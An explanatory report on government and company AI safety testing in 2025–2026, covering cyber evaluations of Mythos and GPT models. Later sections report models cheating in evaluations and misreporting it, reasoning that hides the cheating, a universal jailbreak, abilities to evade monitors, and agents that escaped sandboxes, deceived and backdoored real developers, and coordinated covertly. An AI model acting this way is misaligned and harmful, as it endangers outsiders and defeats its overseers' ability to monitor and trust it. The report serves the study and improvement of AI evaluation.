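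In October 2026 IMDA published a second Starter Kit, for testing AI agents. The kit recommends that companies identify the risks, design realistic tests, analyze the logs, and keep monitoring and retesting, according to CNA's *Singapore forms task force to strengthen defences against AI-enabled cyber threats*. Testers should examine everything the agent did, including which tools it used, what information it opened and whether it stayed within its permissions. More than 20 companies that use or test agents advised on the kit, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also sell AI.

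### What Japanese companies found wanting

Japan's AI Safety Institute released its own free testing software, the AI Safety Evaluation Environment, in September 2025. The software puts into practice the institute's guide to evaluating systems built on language models, which covers ten topics:

- harmful output
- misinformation and manipulation
- fairness
- high-risk or unintended uses
- privacy
- security
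- explainability
- robustness
- data quality
- verifiability, meaning whether others can check the system at each stage from training to use

This list is broader than Singapore's, and a tester can't check all of it with prompts alone. A tester can check robustness by sending garbled text and reading the reply, but needs the company's records to check whether it has properly tracked where its data came from, which is part of data quality.

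In October 2025 the Japan AI Safety Institute set up a task force of companies, including NTT, NEC, Fujitsu and Microsoft, to try the software and suggest improvements. The institute published their findings in April 2026 in the *AI Safety Evaluation Environment Task Force Study Report (FY2025 Edition) Summary*.

The software had practical problems, including too few ready-made datasets for particular uses. Members wanted questions about Japanese concerns, such as public morality and the age of users, and a way to keep test questions out of models' training data. They also wanted faster processing, prominent warnings about critical risks, and several AI graders whose judgments they could compare, because each grader has its own biases. Testing for attacks spread over a long conversation also needed more work.

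Companies also complained that without clear pass marks, staff lacked the confidence to approve a system, which could delay its adoption. They also struggled to show that money spent on safety testing brought a return. The task force called for both minimum and recommended standards for different kinds of risk. In effect, these companies wanted the government to make some of the decisions that IMDA leaves to each firm.

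The institute hopes to present safety testing as an "accelerator" for the use of AI. This may persuade more companies to test, and good results give a company some reason to go ahead with its AI plans. This framing also puts test designers under pressure to make the tests easy to pass.

### Mjölnir and the electricity grid

The US Energy Department's cybersecurity office and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory opened the Mjölnir AI Testbed in April 2026 for models that help with energy operations, planning and grid management. Utilities, vendors and researchers can upload a model and attack it (Department of Energy, *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed*, 2026).

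An attacker might slightly alter the data fed to a utility's demand-forecasting model so that the forecast goes badly wrong, or query the model to recover private training data. Mjölnir's users can carry out attacks and measure how likely a model is to behave unsafely or expose sensitive data, and how well it works when something else has failed. They can also run the same tests on competing models to see which is more robust and by how much.

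How thorough the testing is depends largely on who does it. A vendor wants to sell the model and may stop after a few mild attacks. A utility that tests the model before buying it has more reason to be thorough, because it would have to deal with any blackout the model caused.

In July 2026 the department and the laboratory added Stormbreaker, a testbed for language models and agents. An ordinary benchmark varies only the model, but an agent's performance also depends on its instructions, its tools and the system it works in. According to the Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026), users can change one or more of these components and measure the effect, or make a task steadily harder until the model fails. A grid operator can learn from the second method how much margin there is, which a simple pass wouldn't show.

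### AITE and the problem of leaked questions

A test no longer measures ability accurately once a model has trained on the answers. Suppose a benchmark has 200 questions, and a model can answer 60% of questions of that kind. If it memorized the answers to 50 of them during training, it gets those 50 right plus about 90 of the other 150, for a score of about 140, or 70%. A better model that can answer 65% but has seen none of the questions gets only about 130 right and ranks lower.

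In general, if a share *L* of the questions has leaked and the model's true success rate is *p*, the expected score is

*L* + (1 − *L*) × *p*.

Here that is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.70. A longer benchmark won't fix this if the same share of it has leaked, and will only make the tester more confident in the 70%.

This can happen without cheating, because developers train models on enormous amounts of text from the internet, which can include public benchmarks. A company that tests its chatbot with a public dataset in Moonshot may get an inflated score because the maker of the underlying model trained it on the questions, perhaps unknowingly.

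In July 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) to test AI models on data withheld from their developers. An organization gives NIST a task and suitable data that nobody else can access. Developers submit models, and NIST runs them on the data in an isolated environment. The data's owner learns how the leading models perform on its problem, and developers learn how their models compare with rivals' without seeing the questions (NIST, 2026). NIST protects both the data and the models as controlled unclassified information, a category for government material that is sensitive but not secret.

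The program began with three tests, according to NIST's *AITE Overview*. In each, the model receives text and images and must answer in text.

- **Quantum dots** are tiny semiconductor devices that can hold single electrons and are hard to adjust by hand. The test has 641 trials, which NIST scores by mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between the model's answers and the right ones. One large mistake counts for more than several small ones.
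- **Human genetics** has 10,000 trials on a basic skill for checking variations in the human genome, scored by the average error rate.
- **Public safety** has 3,000 trials in which the model has to recognize emergencies in images. The measure is a detection cost function, which combines missed events and false alarms after giving each a weight.

AITE's first tests measure how well a model does useful work. They don't show whether it would help someone make a weapon, although Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* describes AITE as focused on safety analysis. NIST's *FAQs* also warn that the tests include too few tasks for a good result to predict similar results on new ones. At launch, AITE had results from one example model, and it was to accept only a very limited number of others in its first phase.

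NIST publishes the score of every system submitted to AITE, along with the score's uncertainty and the names of the model and the organization. AITE is much stricter about disclosure than Singapore's sandbox.

Outsiders often find wrong answers in public benchmarks, but they can't check questions that are kept secret. Scores on secret questions can also become less reliable over time. A developer that submits many versions of a model can keep whichever changes raise the score, and slowly fit the model to the test without seeing the questions. Testers have to replace the questions from time to time or limit the number of attempts.

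### DualChem, a test made with a private company

The US center, which is also part of NIST, has shared the work of making a test with Scale AI, a private firm that builds tests for companies and governments. Their agreement dates from February 2025, and its first benchmark, DualChem, appeared in autumn 2026. The center chose chemistry as the subject, and Scale had the capacity to build the test.

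DualChem has 600 questions about chemistry that could be used for good or bad purposes, such as how to synthesize a substance. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale ran about 30 advanced models on them. The models typically got about half right, and the best got about 67%. The margin of error with 600 questions is about four points either way, so the gap between the best model and a typical one is too large to be explained by chance.

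A model that scores high here could help legitimate chemists, but it could also help someone trying to poison people if it answers their questions. Scale's researchers therefore tested whether the models could identify risky questions. The models' risk ratings differed considerably from the experts'. The models usually answered even when they had identified a possible harmful use. The researchers had expected more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, but didn't find that pattern.

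Scale wanted to learn how much a model helps a novice, an effect researchers call uplift. A model's correct answers are only indirect evidence of uplift, because a novice may not understand them or be able to apply them in a laboratory. A direct test would compare people who have the model with people who don't.

Scale keeps the questions secret. This protects the benchmark, but the public has to trust a company with commercial interests. Meta, which builds its own models, bought 49% of Scale in 2025, and Scale would like to make more tests for the government. The center's involvement offers some reassurance, but *First Independent Model Evaluator for the USAISI*, Scale's announcement of the 2025 agreement, offered developers voluntary testing with Scale and let them choose whether to share the results with the center, so a developer could keep a bad result from the government.

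### Better self-assessment or an official label?

These programs are useful to a company that wants to know whether its product works. Participants in the Singapore pilot found it hard even to choose what to test, and a small firm could hardly build Mjölnir's attacks itself. An outside specialist may also notice faults that the application's developers have stopped seeing.

These tools can also help a company look safer than it is. A firm could set itself a low pass mark, run a few easy prompts in Moonshot and tell customers it had followed the government's guide. The sandbox's organizers list the chance to "showcase your effort" as a reason to join, while the scores stay secret. IMDA doesn't certify the applications, and NIST says its results are not an endorsement, but a customer who sees a government agency's name in an advertisement may not read the disclaimer.

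In Japan the label could acquire legal weight. The task force consulted four experts, mostly on law, and then recommended, among other things, that test results be able to serve as evidence that a company had taken reasonable care. This would answer the complaint that safety testing brings no return, since a company could point to its tests if someone sued. The arrangement would serve the public well if the company also had to show all its results and what it did about the bad ones, but poorly if it could pick the tests, set the pass mark and produce only the best score.

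Common standards would make it harder for suppliers to pick easy tests. Singapore has drawn on the Starter Kit and the sandbox to propose an international standard for benchmarking and red-teaming generative AI, according to Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*. Buyers could then write the standard into their contracts, requiring suppliers to follow methods they hadn't chosen, but buyers would still need to ask for the results.

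AITE does the most to prevent selective reporting, because a developer that enters can't choose the questions or hide the score. But entry is voluntary, so a developer that expects to do badly can stay out.

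## Claude Mythos Preview, tested by its maker and by the UK institute

State testing bodies also test the models that applications run on, sometimes before release. Anthropic and the UK institute both tested how well Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026, could carry out cyber-attacks. Both published results, so the company-run and government-run evaluations can be compared directly. The model's skill at finding software flaws can help owners fix them, but it can also help criminals exploit them. Largely because of this skill, Anthropic withheld the model from general release and offered it only to selected organizations that maintain important software, for defensive work.

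### What Anthropic tested

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) includes three cyber tests by the company's own red team. The easiest was Cybench, the public set of capture-the-flag exercises. Anthropic ran 35 of the 40 exercises ten times each, and Mythos Preview solved all of them every time. A perfect score doesn't show how much harder an exercise the model could solve, and some of these public exercises may have been in its training data. Anthropic concluded that Cybench is no longer informative enough for evaluating the best models.

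CyberGym has 1,507 tasks based on real open-source programs. In each task, the model reads a general description of a known flaw and has to reproduce the flaw. With one try at each task, Mythos Preview succeeded on 83%, compared with 67% for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model. With this many tasks, the margin of error is about two points either way, so the gap is too large to be due to luck.

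The most realistic of the three tests used the Firefox 147 browser. Opus 4.6 had found many ways to make this version crash, and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had since fixed the flaws behind them. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 50 groups of these crashes and asked it to turn one into a working attack that would copy a secret file. Anthropic ran five trials from each group, 250 in all, and gave half credit for partial control. Mythos Preview did far better than Opus 4.6, but nearly all its successful trials relied on the same two flaws, whichever group it started from, so the 250 trials were much weaker evidence of general skill than their number suggests. When Anthropic removed the two flaws and repeated the test, Mythos Preview still beat the older models. The test was easier than attacking a real browser because Anthropic left out the sandbox and other defenses that surround the tested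 part of Firefox.

Anthropic's staff also tested the model on current software, with permission where they needed it. With little human help, it found zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in major operating systems and browsers. In many cases it also wrote a working demonstration of an attack.

### What the UK institute tested

The institute used its own tests, which it doesn't publish. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports AISI's results from capture-the-flag tasks at four difficulty levels and from two cyber ranges.

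Each capture-the-flag task tests one skill in isolation. For the two harder levels, the institute gave Mythos Preview five attempts at each task and up to 50 million tokens per attempt. The model succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert-level tasks. Before April 2025, no model could complete any of them.

A real attacker has to combine many such skills. The institute's range "The Last Ones" simulates an attack on a company's network that takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. The institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete them. It gave Mythos Preview ten attempts with up to 100 million tokens each, and the model took over the network in three of them, which no model had done before. Ten attempts are too few to establish how reliably it can do this.

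The institute also counts completed steps, because every earlier model would score zero if only full takeovers counted. On average, Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps and Opus 4.6 completed 16.

The other range, "Cooling Tower", simulates a site with operational technology, the computer systems that control physical machinery. Mythos Preview failed to complete it, but it got stuck in the part of the network made up of ordinary office computers, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial controls.

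Both ranges are easier to attack than a well-run company network. They have no staff watching for intruders, no defensive software, and no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. The institute therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once it had been given access. It couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

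### The two sets of tests compared

Anthropic mainly tested whether the model could find and exploit software flaws, including previously unknown ones. The institute used its ranges to test whether the model could exploit a series of known weaknesses to take over a network. An attacker might need both abilities, so either set of results alone shows only part of the danger. Neither set covers a defended network or measures how much the model would help a human attacker.

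Anthropic had much better access than AISI. It could test versions from throughout training, including one without safeguards, and its staff had used an early version widely since February 24, six weeks before the announcement. Anthropic ran its own cyber tests on the final version, while outside cyber testers worked with an early one. But as a trusted testing partner, AISI can switch off the filters that developers use to block dangerous cyber requests, which gives it more access than ordinary customers have.

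One outside group tested whether an early version of Mythos Preview could do AI research by asking it to rediscover five insights from an unpublished project. The model found four. Anthropic attributes the miss partly to the model's poor judgment about its own ideas and partly to the testers' limited time, which restricted how many experiments the model could run.

The institute can compare companies because it runs the same private tasks on models from several developers, whereas Anthropic compared Mythos Preview's cyber scores with those of earlier Claude models. The institute also published more detail about the ranges. Anthropic's system card has a short account of outside tests that closely matches the institute's results, but it omits the tester's name and the fact that the model took over the network in only three of ten attempts. The card also reports that the model couldn't find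 a new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox, a result missing from the institute's article.

A company can have reasons to exaggerate a danger as well as to play it down, since calling a product "too dangerous to release" also suggests that it is very powerful. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) examined the complaint that Anthropic had exaggerated. Skeptics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. The UK institute had no model to sell, and its tests supported Anthropic's claim of a large advance over earlier models. The tests couldn't confirm the more alarming claims about zero-days, because the institute's article covers only simulated targets.

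The institute's results also went out of date quickly. Anthropic had described the failure on Cooling Tower as a limit on how much the model had improved. By May the institute had tested a version saved later in the model's development. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, that version completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. A pre-release test describes the version the tester received, and a developer can keep improving a model without changing its name.

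### GPT-5.5 and the safeguard that nobody rechecked

OpenAI gave the UK institute and the US center early access to GPT-5.5 in spring 2026. Each received a version close to the one OpenAI planned to launch and another that refused fewer cyber requests.

OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on 15 of its own cyber ranges, with 16 trials at each. It counted a range as passed if the model succeeded at least once, and GPT-5.5 passed 14. This method suits a threat from attackers who can keep trying, but it doesn't show how often the model fails. A model with a 5% chance of success on each trial would pass a range more often than not.

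The UK institute reported success rates of one in ten for GPT-5.5 and three in ten for Mythos Preview at taking over the network in The Last Ones. Both would count as passes under OpenAI's rule. In later results from the institute, GPT-5.5 also succeeded in three of ten attempts. With so few attempts, chance alone could produce the difference between one success and three.

On the expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 66.7% of attempts and solved 90.5% of the tasks at least once in five tries. GPT-5.4 had solved 71.4% at least once. These percentages and their margins of error are consistent with a set of 21 tasks, of which GPT-5.5 solved 19 and GPT-5.4 solved 15. If there were 21 tasks, each accounts for almost five percentage points, and Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 in success per attempt, 73% to 67%, is equivalent to little more than one task. The institute treated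 Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 as roughly equal on these tasks.

The US center found that GPT-5.5 was better than earlier GPT models at capture-the-flag tasks and at finding flaws. Its experts also questioned the model by hand and saw only a marginal improvement over GPT-5.3-Codex, an earlier OpenAI model for programming. OpenAI's summary of the center's cyber tests contains no scores, so readers can't tell how large either difference was.

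The UK institute also tested GPT-5.5's safeguards. In six hours, its experts developed a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including when the model was acting as an agent. OpenAI then made several changes to the safeguards. The institute tried to check them, but it couldn't confirm that the final safeguards worked because the version it received was misconfigured.

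OpenAI reports that the final safeguards blocked every serious cyber jailbreak it had verified in separate campaigns with outside red-teamers. This is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't show whether the safeguards would have stopped the institute's experts, who might have needed only a small change to their attack.

### More computing power, higher scores

The institute's estimates for both models are probably too low, because the models were still making progress on the ranges when they reached the 100-million-token limit. An agent with more tokens can explore more options, check its work and recover from mistakes.

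AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the private testing firm Irregular, measured this effect. Models solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only after it raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of points to the success rate:

success rate ≈ *a* + *b* × log₂(*T*),

where *T* is the number of tokens allowed, *b* is the gain from each doubling and *a* sets the starting level. The institute gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. A 25-fold increase is about 4.6 doublings, so *b* is about 5.4 points. If the pattern continued, another 25 points would take another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens per attempt. The pattern must break down at some point, since no model can succeed more than 100%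 of the time.

Attempts limited to 50 million tokens cost the institute about $10 each on average. A test with 20 tasks and ten attempts at each would cost about $2,000, or $50,000 with 25 times the tokens if costs rose in proportion. A government can afford that for an important model. Time may be the bigger problem because, although a tester can run many attempts at once, the agent in a long attempt has to see the result of each step before choosing the next.

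A low token limit hides ability on long tasks more than on short ones, because it cuts off the longest tasks first. These include the sustained attacks that worry governments most. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from summer 2026, compares the fewest tokens any agent needed for a task with the time a skilled person would take. In cybersecurity and software engineering, the tokens needed rose with human time raised to a power between about 0.7 and 1, so a task that takes a person twice as long requires roughly 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. No model completed The Last Ones with a limit below 30 million tokens.

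The limit also affects estimates of progress. The institute calculates a time horizon for each model, which is how long an expert would need for tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. One recent model's horizon on cyber tasks was about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens and about four hours with 50 million. Newer models gained more from extra tokens than older ones, so the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper at the higher limit. A tester that keeps the same low limit for years to make results comparable will underestimate both the latest models and the speed of progress.

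Extra computing power doesn't always help. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. The gains seem largest where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running a program to see whether it works.

A model's success is much more informative than its failure when the tester has less time or computing power than the developer. If an agent takes over a simulated network in a three-day test, the tester has found a dangerous ability. If the agent fails, the tester has learned only that it failed within those limits, and a patient criminal may use more time or computing power. The institute now tests models with several budgets and reports how the score changes between them. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, the test hasn't reached the model's limit.

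### Models that cheat

Cheating distorts scores in the other direction. In the institute's cyber tasks, a model is supposed to hack only certain targets and follow certain rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as reaching the goal through a shortcut that the rules forbid or that the task wasn't meant to allow. Without being prompted to cheat, models searched the internet for solutions, attacked computers that weren't targets, including the one they were running on, and probed the testing software to see whether it would leak the answer.

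All five models in the analysis tried it. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* lists how often:

| Model | Developer | Attempts in which the model tried to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% |

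These are minimum figures, because the institute found the cases with an automated monitor that may have missed some. More capable models didn't cheat more often, and the institute thinks how a developer trains a model affects cheating more than the model's ability does.

In one case, the institute had set up a task incorrectly, which made it impossible to solve. The model under test ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own testing systems. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage, but it could have succeeded against a tester with weaker security.

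If a model cheats in 8% of its attempts and every one is scored as a success, its success rate over hundreds of attempts will be at most eight percentage points too high. On a cyber range with ten attempts, a single fake success could raise the count from two takeovers to three. The institute's staff therefore read transcripts by hand before publishing capability results, and they believe no successful cheating remains in the published scores.

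Two quicker checks were unreliable. When the institute asked models whether they had done anything suspicious, they didn't consistently admit it, and they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time. The reasoning that models write as they work often didn't reveal the cheating either. For Opus 4.7, 87% of the cheating actions had no accompanying reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the cheating in 40% of cases. The institute left GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of this part of the analysis because OpenAI hadn't given it full access to those models' reasoning, which OpenAI's own staff can read.

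CAISI has also found agents using their tools to cheat in its evaluations, and cheating seriously disrupted METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Larger computing budgets make checking for cheating harder, because longer attempts produce longer transcripts. A tester with a week before launch has to divide it between running longer attempts and checking how the agents got their results. Attempts that are too short make a model look safer than it is, but without enough checking, undetected cheating can make it look more capable than it is.

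### Who decided on the release

Anthropic says it restricted Mythos Preview mainly because its own testing showed that the model could find and exploit zero-days in major operating systems and browsers. The company had also given the model to several outside groups, including government organizations, and used their results in its overall risk assessment. The UK institute's findings were consistent with Anthropic's, but there is no public evidence that they changed the decision.

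The company's Responsible Scaling Policy didn't require the restriction either. Anthropic judged that the risk of catastrophe remained low under the policy and held the model back anyway. Another company with the same test results, or Anthropic under more commercial pressure, could have released it without breaking any rule of its own.

The UK institute had a clearer effect on GPT-5.5, since OpenAI changed the safeguards after seeing the jailbreak. But OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group found that the safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk, and the company launched the model without the institute's confirmation.

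Besides informing Anthropic, the institute used its Mythos Preview results to warn British organizations that more models with these abilities were likely, and to urge them to install security updates, control access and keep proper logs. It also tracks cyber capabilities to help the government prepare. This work is useful even when the developer has already made its decision.

### State testing in the system cards of autumn 2026

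By summer, the UK institute was testing more than cyber skills before models were released. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 includes sections on the institute's tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) and monitorability. Monitorability is how easily a person or another program can notice misbehavior by reading a model's reasoning and watching its actions.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and rated it "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes the UK institute's pre-release tests of monitorability. Without writing down any reasoning, Astra could solve mathematics problems that take a person about 31 minutes, compared with less than four minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. When the institute told the models to follow a rule about what they wrote in their reasoning, Astra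 obeyed in 93% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 48%. A model with these abilities can do more reasoning without writing it down and has more control over what a monitor sees.

The institute concluded that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but it didn't test whether the model would succeed. The institute also ran short of time and couldn't finish testing Astra as an agent, the setting where evasion could do the most damage. OpenAI published these limitations along with the scores.

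The card's section on cyber capabilities, the area where Astra had just reached OpenAI's highest danger level, includes no results from a government body. Irregular is the only outside tester in that section. A government body may have tested these capabilities privately, but if so, its findings aren't public.

Irregular's results also illustrate the advantage of having plenty of computing power for testing. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it didn't break into any fully hardened target. When OpenAI's experts gave Astra its highest reasoning setting and up to 64 helper agents, it found an unknown flaw and used it to break a hardened operating system's defenses within 12 hours. It also produced a working attack on the official release of a browser in a total of 41 hours. The targets differed, so the comparison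 isn't exact, but here the company found a more serious danger than the outside tester.

The UK's AI Security Institute continued testing Astra after the launch. Its list of publications dates its report on Astra's simulated supply-chain attacks to September 28, when Astra had been in public use for 25 days.

Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the UK institute while the White House's request was in force. Anthropic says Mythos 5.1 and its sister model, Fable 5.1, had the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any models it had released. In April, readers could compare the company's tests of Mythos Preview with the institute's, but when Mythos 5.1 came out, they had no British results to check that claim against.

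## The July 2026 incident in the UK institute's own tests

Between July 25 and 28, 2026, AI agents that the UK institute was testing tried to attack real people and organizations on the internet. The institute was comparing a new cyber range with an older one, using 122 runs across seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions that went beyond the test, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Seventeen came from Mythos 5, a later relative of Mythos Preview that Anthropic offers only to selected organizations, and two came from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

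The models are easier to compare by runs than by actions. Nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%) involved at least one of the actions, compared with one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 (3%), which accounted for both of that model's actions. But the runs weren't independent, because some agents used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) adds that the institute hasn't shown that it tested the two models under matching conditions.

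### An attack on a stranger's software

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent had to find protected data in a simulated company network. When its first attempts failed, it searched the internet for anything connected to the exercise. A matching keyword and domain name led it to two software developers who had nothing to do with the test.

The agent planned to hide malicious code in one developer's project and wait for an automatic update to carry the code into the range. On GitHub, a website where programmers share code, it offered the developer a working bug fix with the malicious code hidden in it. The plan couldn't have worked, because the project had no link to the range, but the malicious code could have compromised other people who used the software.

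Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, noticed the code and posted a warning. The agent denied the accusation, replaced the code with another malicious version, and used a second account to pose as a user who had reviewed the change. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, Demir didn't realize he was arguing with an AI agent and began to doubt his own conclusion. He then ran the code in his own sandbox and confirmed it was malicious. The developer rejected the code.

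The agent also sent the developers deceptive messages and planted hidden instructions for their AI coding assistants. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* describes a separate run in which another Mythos 5 agent published its account details for other agents on the same test to use, and later left instructions for working together.

Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* quotes from the attacking agent's reasoning. Early on, the agent ruled out one method because causing real harm was "completely off the table". It then went back and forth about whether it was in a simulation, and later wrote that "the consequences are genuine" and carried on. The institute couldn't say when, or to what extent, the agent understood that its actions were real.

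### Why the test was so permissive

The institute had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters for dangerous cyber requests. Both choices were common in tests of dangerous capabilities. With the filters on, a low score may show only that the filters worked, and a determined attacker may get past them. An agent without internet access may also seem less dangerous than it is, since a human attacker can download tools and look things up.

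These conditions put a skilled agent, instructed to hack, on the same network as everyone else. No agent broke out of the sandbox or tried to, but the sandbox protected only the institute's own systems. The cyber ranges, where the agents' job was to attack, were the institute's only evaluations without fine-grained network controls.

The institute also had no monitoring designed to follow the runs live. Its general security monitoring raised an alert on the morning of July 28, when data began leaving through a network that hides where traffic comes from. Demir, a stranger to the institute, recognized the attack and gave a warning while the agent was still running.

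Some tasks also had faulty prompts, which in several runs implied that the agent could succeed only by going outside the exercise. These faults don't fully explain the attacks, because some agents went outside even with correct instructions. The institute also hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it thought models trained by their developers to behave well might not need such instructions.

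The institute had reason to doubt this by July 25. Four days earlier, it had published an analysis of cheating that described a model attacking the institute's own testing systems. OpenAI had also just disclosed that its agents had broken into another company during a test. Obsolete asks why the institute then ran hacking tests on the open internet without better monitoring. The institute concedes it had accepted the risk with earlier models and didn't reconsider quickly enough as the models improved.

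Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, defended the experiment as "good science and reasonable practice" in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, but he thought purpose-built monitoring should have been running from the start. He seems right, because the argument for internet access is that it makes the tests realistic, and a monitor that can stop an agent reduces realism much less than cutting the connection would.

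### From the alert to the security changes

Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes of the alert. Within an hour they had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. Over the following days they reviewed the other runs and worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left and notify the users involved.

The institute published its findings on August 4, a week after the alert, with a 35-page technical report. It also began searching old tests for similar behavior and had scanned about 40,000 transcripts by the time iTnews reported on the incident. It planned an independent review by the nonprofit METR, but the two hadn't yet settled what the review would cover.

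OpenAI replied that the test conditions "do not reflect ordinary use". That is true, but companies also run models internally without their usual safeguards, and an agent can do damage there before any customer has access to it. Anthropic called for stronger shared standards for building and securing test environments and began its own investigation.

In August the AI Security Institute promised tighter network controls, live monitoring that could block an agent, and checks that each task had a permitted solution. Staff would have to justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default. On October 1 the institute published an update on the changes it had made and the work that remained. According to Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5*, the institute decided to run future evaluations without internet access. This would protect outsiders, but testers would have to supply in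 advance any tools an agent might otherwise download, and a missing tool could lower the agent's score.

### Telling the model that its target was real

On October 23 the institute and Anthropic published separate analyses of why Mythos 5 had attacked. The institute's researchers gave the model a summary of the agent's actions up to a certain point, then either let it continue or asked whether continuing would be harmful. In some versions they edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test.

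The edits didn't reduce the rate of attacks, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. The model often agreed that an attack would be harmful and then attacked anyway. It often wrongly concluded that the target was simulated, but never made the opposite mistake. Ordinary confusion should produce errors in both directions. The institute called the pattern motivated reasoning, meaning reasoning biased towards conclusions that let the model continue its task.

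Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the run from a chosen point, Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack in 83% of the replays, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. Every replay started partway through a run that had already led to an attack, so the 83% is not an estimate of how often a new test would end in one.

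The replays help with a disagreement about what caused the incident. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She thinks talk of AI "going rogue" hides the human decisions behind the incident. Those decisions made the attack possible, but they can't explain why Mythos 5 attacked much more often than other models in similar conditions.

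Motivated reasoning also makes a model harder to supervise, since a monitor that reads the reasoning may classify the excuse as valid. Anthropic found this when it tested its monitors on a different Mythos 5 incident. The monitors that read reasoning after the event would have missed the incident because they classified the model's claim that it was in a simulation as true. New monitors that can block actions as they happen reliably caught such behavior.

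The institute has since studied similar behavior in simulations, where the agents can't reach real victims. In September, it found that GPT-6 Astra carried out more supply-chain attacks than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. Both findings can be true, because a model may improve on average while getting worse in one respect. Someone who read only OpenAI's overall finding would not learn about the increase in supply-chain attacks.

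Simulations have a different weakness, which is that models can recognize them. Anthropic built one with a task that had no permitted solution, and Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, were willing to do so about 30% of the time, but only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. The test therefore can't show what those two models would do to a real target.

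### The companies' incidents that summer

OpenAI's agents had escaped from an internal hacking test in July. The test gave them network access only for installing software, but they found a previously unknown flaw in the system that provided this access and used it to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face used AI to detect the intrusion and announced it before OpenAI explained its part, according to IT Brew's *OpenAI’s cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox*.

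Two days after the disclosure, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company was still doing a "full investigation" (Gold, 2026, *What went wrong*). In August, OpenAI researchers revealed that the agents had used an internal software system as a message board for weeks, sharing stolen credentials and dividing up work. When the company deleted the board, the agents created another.

Anthropic's incidents had a simpler cause. The testing firm Irregular built tests in which Claude was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake left the connection open. In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. In another, Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public library of programs. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security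 company's database.

Anthropic found three such incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed them on July 30. Two of the affected organizations that Anthropic reached hadn't noticed anything, according to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*. On August 4, the day of the UK institute's report, OpenAI disclosed that its models had also broken into a real website during one of Irregular's tests. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says a human oversight led to the choice of a fictional company name that matched a real domain.

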